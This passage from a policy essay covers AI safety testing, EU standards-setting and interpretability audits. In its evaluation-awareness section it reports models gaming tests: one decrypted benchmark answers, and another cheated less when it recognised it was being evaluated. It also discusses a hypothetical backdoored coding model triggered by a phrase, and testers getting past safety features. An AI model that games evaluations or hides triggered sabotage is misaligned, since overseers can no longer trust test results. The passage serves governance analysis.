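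Outside testers also have the problem that the people who know best how to get the most out of a model usually work for its developer. When ARC tested Anthropic's models, it kept some details of its methods from the company to protect the integrity of the audit. After reading the final report, Anthropic staff saw that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behavior had they known those details. Testers who accept such help depend on a company that would like its model to seem safe, but testers who refuse it may underestimate the danger.

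Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities, concluded that evaluation was more of an art than a science. Its staff pointed out that even shoes are bent repeatedly to test for fatigue. They compared AI evaluation to aviation in the early twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Aviation matured, in their account, after about 1960, when it had safety standards backed by statistics. They also cited a finding that small changes in formatting could move some open models' accuracy by up to 76 points, a swing that a mature test would not allow.

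Researchers with a longer history in AI evaluation replied in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) that they supported the overall message but had comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Apollo Research had credited earlier work on fairness testing and benchmarks, and had called only the testing of dangerous abilities very young. Even so, if the critics were right, some of what the AI safety field lacked was already available from neighboring fields it hadn't consulted enough.

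### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 10 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time. For n runs,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 runs, the limit is about 26 percent. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail all 10 runs in about one of every 18 such tests.

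| Runs with no success | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a bad outcome never occurs in more than about 30 test runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. Apollo Research wanted evaluations that could eventually support a statement such as "the bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 uses", which would take about 30,000 runs without a bad outcome. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for tasks that take a model hours and need an expert to grade them.

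The number of test runs matters a great deal if a law depends on the result. Say a developer may release a model if it shows no ability to complete some attack, and the model fails 100 times out of 100. Its success rate could still be 3 percent. At that rate, a user who tried 100 times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The clean result is therefore not very reassuring for a computer attack, where failed attempts may take little effort and be easy to recognize. It is more reassuring if each attempt takes months in a laboratory. The number of runs a law should require depends on the threat model, and a law that only requires developers to "test" lets them stop after 10 runs.

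The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Repeating a badly worded prompt a hundred times tightly limits the estimate of how often that prompt works, but provides almost no information about how often a better one would.

### Trials with people

For biological weapons, testers mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with other available help, such as a search engine. The direct way to measure it is to give the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of people and compare how well the two halves do.

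*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early test of models from the summer of 2023 at the research organization RAND. Twelve teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had one of two language models. Experts graded the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

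The comparison group was only four teams, so the trial could miss a fairly large effect. Partway through, the researchers added a team that was very experienced with language models, because some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding regular teams. Mouton and colleagues accepted that differences between the people probably mattered much more than access to a model.

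OpenAI's trial was bigger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists in that half got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called the uplift mild and said it was not statistically significant.

That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, so it is standard to demand stronger evidence from each one. OpenAI's researchers did this, and acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else. The correction reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely, and the researchers pointed out that a miss can be much worse in a search for danger.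 They also had an unusual reason to keep the trial small, because every participant would learn something about making biological threats.

None of these people had to do any laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial that the earlier trials had substituted for. In the summer of 2025 they put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a relatively safe virus. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from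 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the model group had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they planned after the fact, and estimated that a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

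In the same month, Zhang and colleagues reported that beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them on biology problems that people can do at a computer. The models often did better alone, so the beginners were not getting all they could from them. The two results are compatible, because a model can supply most of what someone needs to pass an exam but much less of what they need to do laboratory work. But a regulator who had seen only one of the studies would have got the wrong idea.

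The laboratory trial, with 153 people, was also too small. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80 percent chance would require roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. They also warned against treating their result as a worst case, since beginners will get better at using models and developers will build tools that make models easier to use.

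Measuring biological uplift well therefore takes a laboratory, several hundred volunteers and most of a year. The study came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by that December the newest models it had tested were more than a year old. No regulator could run such a trial on every release. A large trial can check whether the quick tests are any good, but in 2023 nobody had run one.

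### Models that recognize a test

Testing has become harder since 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the official review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in the world. The gap exists partly because proxy tasks differ from real ones, which is a familiar problem. A newer cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently because of it.

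A model that recognizes a test can score higher because of it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

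Recognizing a test can also make a model look better behaved than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by LessWrong forum user peralice (2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental loopholes in an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days and its author called it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on an obvious trap is weak evidence of honesty.

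Developers have started to publish figures on models' awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that this awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. These figures come from the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a release, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema found that the card gave no real estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction. Without that, readers can't tell how far to correct the card's other results.

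Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This may also explain why Fable 5.2 reacted so sharply, because the added line revealed that the benchmark was about behavior. If so, testers should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about whether it can guess what they are looking for.

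Governments can at least run their own tests now, so they no longer have to take a developer's word for a result. Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations consistently, which Zhang and colleagues used for part of their study. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with access the companies gave voluntarily. Government testers still face the same weak proxies and test-aware models as everyone else.

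### Building a law on an imperfect test

Apollo Research feared that a company would go to court if an evaluation kept its model off the market, and doubted that the evaluations of early 2024 could survive legal scrutiny. Worse, a weak test may reassure people. After the RAND trial, its publishers announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, because the teams had only planned attacks. More generally, Bengio and colleagues argue that finding no risk in a test does not show that the risk is low.

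Without tests, officials have to rely on training compute or on what a developer tells them, and both are worse guides. A test is also more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails, because one properly documented success shows that the model can do the task, however small the sample, while ten failures prove little. OpenAI described its own trial as an early attempt at a "tripwire", a signal to be cautious and test further. Such a signal can be useful long before anyone can certify that a model is safe.

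Companies came to use tests this way themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out their new models giving beginners meaningful help with biological weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards. Anthropic based its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4 partly on uplift trials with beginners.

So imperfect tests were worth requiring in 2023, as long as the law imposed duties when a test gave a worrying result or couldn't rule one out, and never treated a pass as proof of safety. A law that granted permission on the basis of a pass would reward the developer who ran the fewest trials and put the least effort into elicitation. Under the cautious approach, some models will have safeguards they don't need. That may have happened in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which was among the models in the laboratory trial where beginners got at most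 modest help. But Anthropic had to decide on the safeguards in May of that year, before the trial had begun.

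## Writing technical standards

When a law requires developers to test their models, someone still has to decide how much testing is enough. Legislators usually leave details like this to a technical standard, which assessors can check a company or its model against.

The European Union has regulated many products this way since 1985. According to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, legislators set only "essential requirements", and the Commission asks a standards body to write a harmonised standard with the technical details. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Any company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it has met the matching part of the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks a product breaks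 the law has to prove it. A weak standard can therefore do harm by giving a careless company a good legal defense.

### Rules for companies and rules for models

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguished standards for products from standards for management processes. A process standard covers how a company works. For a frontier model, it might require the developer to assess the risk of misuse before release and have a senior manager sign the assessment. A performance standard, which is one kind of product standard, sets what the product must achieve or must not do. It might allow the model to complete no more than 5 of 200 specified tasks with its refusals switched off.

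Process standards spread easily because almost any company can adopt them. By 2017, organizations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, even though certifying one site could cost over $100,000. A certified factory must have a system for managing its pollution, but the standard does not limit how much it pollutes. Cihon credited the standard with spreading good practice to middling firms, but acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems.

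The AI standards available in 2023 covered how companies manage AI and its risks. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework that January, a voluntary guide that sorts a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued guidance on AI risk management the same year, followed by ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A company could apply all three to a frontier model or to a spam filter. None of them set a level of dangerous ability at which a developer had to stop.

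No standard in 2023 set a testable requirement for a frontier model, and basic terms were still unsettled. In early 2024 Apollo Research told NIST that even "evaluation" and "red-teaming" had few authoritative definitions, and that the best gap for the agency to fill was standards for evaluating frontier models. CSET, the Georgetown research center, advised Congress that each leading company was probably testing to a different standard. It also found common standards lacking for AI in health care, hiring and policing, so people working on those more familiar risks were not much further ahead.

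### Who writes a standard

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies, are responsible for writing the technical standards. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national body. Working groups of these experts draft each text and debate it until they reach consensus, which in standards work does not require unanimity.

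The draft then goes out for public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the procedure for one AI standard. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organizations could also comment. The working group has to resolve the comments, and then the text normally goes to a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and decides whether to cite it. Outsiders can comment during the enquiry, but they may have to pay to read the draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management.

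Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. The Commission replied that in a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants with corporate clients. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

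Up to seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, but they have no vote and do not draft. Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives ETUC an average of about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. The AI safety field's donors could easily have paid for a similar presence.

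### Cihon's proposal

Cihon had urged the field to do roughly that in 2019, when he was a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He noticed that leading AI laboratories concerned about safety were "conspicuously absent" from standards committees. He expected companies to write standards that helped them sell products, because customers want products that work together. But customers have little reason to ask for safe practices inside a research laboratory, so he thought standards for those practices would not appear without a deliberate effort by AI researchers.

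He recommended that laboratories hire or train people who understood standards, and that researchers join the existing committees. They could also draft a standard on their own and hand it to an international body later. Committees give weight to technical arguments, so he thought a single researcher could have more influence by serving on one than by testifying to a legislature.

Some groups took up the argument. FHI (Cihon's institute), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and university centers at Berkeley (CLTC) and Cambridge (CFI) jointly warned NIST against relying mainly on companies to say which standards were needed. Five years after Cihon's report, though, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still used his description of the committees' priorities as market efficiency and ethics. The Commission's examples of other civil society groups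 active in JTC 21 were 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit. None of them works mainly on catastrophic risk.

Individual safety researchers may well have joined without outsiders noticing, since the committee doesn't publish its members' employers. But the field seems to have found it easier to write to standards bodies than to serve on their committees. Committee work is slow and rarely leads to a publication, and the field was so small that anyone who joined would have been taking time from other work.

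### The European standards arrive late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It wanted them by April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concerned what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

The committee could not simply adopt the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirement that companies have a quality management system, partly because "risk" had different meanings in the two texts. The European draft on risk management illustrates what the Act needed. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is not meant for managing the risks an organization itself faces.

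In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That April, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably run into 2026. Smith blamed the complexity of the task, limited resources, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in memory, which made agreement slower. It was hard to include the wider range of people that campaigners wanted and still finish the standards on time, as companies wanted.

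The Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. Slides from the Council of the EU give the new deadline as August 2026, the same month in which the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to put the standards into practice.

CEN and CENELEC then took unusual steps to speed up the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if countries had supported it at the enquiry stage. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September the boards decided to register no new AI proposals outside the Commission's request until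 the enquiries on the requested standards had finished. Anyone with a new proposal for testing frontier models would have had to wait until then.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, 41 months after the original request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development that October. The risk management standard, which the committee began in April 2024, was in public enquiry in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN.

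*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act and gives the late standards as one reason. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later.

None of this work produced a test for dangerous abilities. The draft on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The AI safety field could not have prevented most of the delay, which came from a committee working on other subjects. Even if the field had finished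 a standard for frontier models in 2023, there would have been no European request to submit it under.

### A code of practice and some guidance

The AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code, and they worked from September 2024 to July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants on three drafts. Ten months is fast compared with JTC 21's work. The experts could decide the final text themselves, without a vote by national bodies.

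This time people from the field led the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups on safety. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had helped Cihon with his 2019 report, was vice-chair of another. Cihon had wanted researchers to work through the established standards bodies, but they had much more influence when the Commission bypassed those bodies.

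The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and contains ten commitments. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and use it to examine four dangers: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test its models against those limits, protect the models from theft, and send the AI Office a report on each model. It must also report serious incidents.

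Many of these are process requirements, and some are hard to check. The eighth commitment, for example, requires a company to say who is responsible for managing risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of this commitment, with a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarification. The document is useful, and it would have helped assessors a year earlier.

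The code is also legally weaker than a standard. Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament points out, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for complying with the Act. A developer who follows the code has good evidence that it is obeying the law, but the authorities don't have to presume so.

In the United States, NIST did part of what Executive Order 14110 had asked. In July 2024 it published a generative AI supplement to its AI risk framework and draft guidance on preventing misuse of frontier models. It revised the draft in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers identify likely attackers, measure how much a model would help them, and decide before deployment what risk is unacceptable. Both documents are voluntary. The guidance gave companies a sensible order of work, but because it left them to set the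 limits, an assessor could not use it to fail a model.

### Checking one duty in 2023 and in 2026

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a company reports that it red-teamed a new model to see whether it would help with biological weapons and found nothing serious, an assessor has to decide whether the company has met this requirement.

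In 2023 an assessor would have struggled to interpret the word "red-teamed". In its comments to NIST, Apollo Research defined red-teaming as finding out whether an ability exists at all, and benchmarking as estimating how often a behavior would occur in normal use. Others used the terms differently. A company could have said it had evaluated a model whether it had run a multiple-choice exam or hired virologists for a month.

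Apollo Research also listed what a good evaluation needs, including a defined threat, varied prompts, repeated runs, and any tools users could add to the model. It had followed this process in its own study of deception, and ran an extra experiment to test whether the model's reasoning scratchpad had caused the behavior. An assessor in early 2024 could have used the list, but no rule required companies to follow it.

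| Assessor's question | In 2023 | In late 2026, under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company test for this danger? | The company chose whether to test and what to publish | The code names the danger, and the AI Office receives a report |
| Did testers try hard enough? | No agreed measure | They must match the effort of a realistic attacker, which takes judgment to check |
| Did outsiders take part? | Only if the company invited them | Yes, with exceptions, such as when the company can't find qualified evaluators |
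| Was the result too dangerous? | No agreed limit | The assessor compares it with a limit the company set for itself |

By late 2026 the assessor can catch a company that skipped a test, left out tools an attacker would have, or released a model that exceeded the company's own limit. The AI Office has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, so a bad report can have consequences. But two companies that follow the code can still set different limits, get the same test result, and reach opposite decisions about release.

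### The risk of writing a standard too early

There was a reasonable argument for not writing standards in 2023, because researchers were still working out how to test models and a standard would have locked in their early methods. Apollo Research noted that developers can game a benchmark, and that rapid improvement in models can make it uninformative. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had tied legal duties to benchmark scores, and rules of that kind become outdated as models change. If meeting a standard created a presumption of conformity with the law, a company could keep using an obsolete test to defend itself legally.

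Government involvement might make this worse. Brookings (2024) warned that it can undermine the research-driven, adaptable way standards bodies work at their best. Europe's process has also been slow. If the committee had settled on a test for dangerous abilities in May 2023 and taken as long as it did over quality management, the test would have gained legal force in October 2026. It would have contained nothing about models that recognize when they are being tested. It might never have gained legal force at all, because the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, and in 2023 scores could still shift depending on how the questions were formatted.

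A standard can be useful without a pass mark. One written in 2023 could have required developers to report how many times they ran each test, what prompts and tools they used, whether the model's refusals were switched on, and who did the testing. These requirements don't depend on a mature science of evaluation, and they would still be current. They would also have helped a regulator judge how much a clean result proved. A few experienced testers could have drafted such a standard in weeks, but the field had no agreed version to give NIST or the Commission.

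The European code instead requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so the duty can change as methods improve without a new vote. The AI Office and the company then have to agree on what the state of the art is, and the company usually has more people who know. Cihon thought standards committees were well suited to deciding which research was mature enough to rely on. They may be, but a committee that needs three years to decide would be judging methods that developers have already replaced.

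## Auditing a model by looking inside it

A good testing standard lets an assessor find out what a model does in tests, but Chuck Schumer also wanted to know why it does it. In the June 2023 speech that launched his framework, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called explainability one of the thorniest issues in AI and "perhaps the most important of all". He thought users should be able to ask why a system chose one answer over another and get a simple explanation. He wanted companies to develop a system that would produce these explanations, without being forced to reveal their algorithms.

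Experts warned Schumer that explainability might be impossible, but he kept it in his plan anyway, according to Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had been around those conversations. Klein said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wanted it too. He thought a political campaign could win a law requiring so much interpretability (the ability to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations) that it would make the major systems "null and void right now". Developers could not have complied because they didn't know how to explain their models' behavior this way.

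Reporters at Time asked researchers about Schumer's plan that week. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, saw gaps between what policymakers thought was possible and "the technical realities". Tools existed for explaining simpler systems, such as software that decides on loans, but they often disagreed. One tool might attribute a rejection to an applicant's credit rating, and another to the applicant's income. These tools didn't work for large language models. Asking a chatbot for its reasons didn't work either. In one experiment, models gave stereotyped answers about who had probably committed a crime, and their explanations left out the stereotype. Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's nonprofit research lab, expected that a strict law would either stifle innovation or go unenforced.

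One of Schumer's forums that fall covered explainability and copyright. WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) lists Cynthia Rudin, who directs Duke University's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab, among the invited speakers. The following May, Schumer's group proposed $32 billion for research and development and left regulation to Senate committees, a plan that Engadget's *Chuck Schumer is dropping the ball on regulating AI* criticized.

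### What an internal audit would have to show

Schumer's user wants the reason for one answer, but an auditor of a frontier model needs to know whether anything inside it would cause dangerous behavior in situations nobody has tried. For example, a programming model might write secure code until a request contains a certain phrase, then start inserting flaws. Testers who never type the phrase will see nothing wrong.

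If auditors find the mechanism behind such behavior, they can switch it off and see whether the behavior stops. If it does, that can be convincing evidence that the mechanism exists and does what they think. But to show that a model has no harmful mechanism, they would have to account for everything else in it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how internal evidence could help. Suppose auditors want to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. They can pose as liberals and conservatives and compare the answers, but they can only try so many questions. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from it. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is better evidence than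 many harmless answers, although a classifier may also fail because the model stores the information in a form the classifier can't detect.

### One kind of sentence in GPT-2 small

AI safety researchers had been working on this problem before any senator asked about it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behavior in a language model from end to end. They worked mainly at the nonprofit Redwood Research and studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019.

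The behavior was picking the right name to finish a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's. To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence like this and replaced one head's output with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that head was involved.

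The resulting circuit, meaning the part of the model responsible for the behavior, consists of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To check the explanation, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. This preference averaged 3.56 for the whole model. When they neutralized the attention heads outside the circuit, the average came within 0.46 of that, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

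Wang and colleagues then switched off all the main name-copying heads in the model, which should have ruined its performance. The preference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name, had taken over the job. The researchers added these backups to the circuit and set a harder test, called completeness. If you remove any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, the two should still behave alike:

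|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, too many to test them all. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they searched for sets that would make it fail, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference. The explanation had left out some part of the model that was still performing the task. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had matched the full model even more closely on ordinary sentences, so a close match is weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

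This matters for safety because, if the behavior had been inserting security flaws, an auditor could have found the mechanism, explained 87 percent of the behavior, switched off the mechanism's main components, and still had a model that inserted flaws.

The work did help the researchers find a weakness. They knew that the model relied on spotting the repeated name, so they wrote passages that repeated both names. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

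### Explaining neurons one at a time

Researchers can't analyze a frontier model by hand, one kind of sentence at a time. On 9 May 2023, a week before Sam Altman testified in the Senate, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an attempt to automate part of this work. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text along with how strongly a neuron, one of a language model's basic units, responded to each word. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text. The researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual responses.

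They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest responses. The vast majority scored poorly, and the method worked less well on larger models.

Even a good score meant only that the explanation predicted when a neuron was active. A neuron that responds to periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and an auditor would want to know which. OpenAI wrote that it still had a long way to go before such techniques could reveal behaviors like dishonesty.

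### How dictionary learning works

Individual neurons turned out to be a poor unit for explaining how a model works. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

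If a model has two neurons, its activity at any moment is a point on a flat surface. You could assign three concepts to three directions on that surface, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the activity shows which one, so two neurons can represent three concepts. It is harder to tell which concepts are present when there are several at once, so this works best for concepts that seldom occur together. Most concepts are absent from most text, and a real model has thousands of neurons, so it can represent a great many concepts this way.

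Dictionary learning tries to recover those directions, which researchers call features. Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, described the neurons' activity x on a given piece of text as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed baseline, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The researchers did not choose the features. They trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find directions that minimize

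reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes the network for reproducing the activity badly, and the second for using many features at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The network therefore has to describe each piece of text with a few features from a long list. A person then looks at the text that activates a feature most strongly and names the feature.

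Bricken and colleagues applied this to a single-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activity and mostly studied a run that produced 4,096 features. Individual features responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human judge who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had described similar work by a separate group a few weeks earlier.

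Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so there is nothing to check the autoencoder's features against. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* still gave an optimistic view, describing the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

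In October 2023, less than four weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, researchers could explain how one small model completed one kind of sentence, and list features in a one-layer model. They could not have audited GPT-4 with these methods, even if OpenAI had given them a copy.

### What auditors may see

OpenAI would not have given outside auditors a copy of its model. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that the publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied on querying the model and reading its outputs, sometimes with a little documentation. They call this black-box access and distinguish it from several other kinds of access.

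| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Test questions and handwritten attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, without copying it | Further training, automated attacks and interpretability |
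| White-box | The model itself, including its weights | The same, on the auditor's own terms |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a problem to its source, and choosing better tests |

Much of the case for white-box access doesn't depend on interpretability. With the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. These inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Auditors can also train the model a little further. Researchers had shown that a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so this is a good way to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Both techniques existed in 2023, and a law could have given auditors the access they needed to use them.

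Companies worry, with some reason, that auditors will leak a model or its secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Financial auditors already see confidential information under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks. Remote access still needed research, because an auditor who can request enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct the model.

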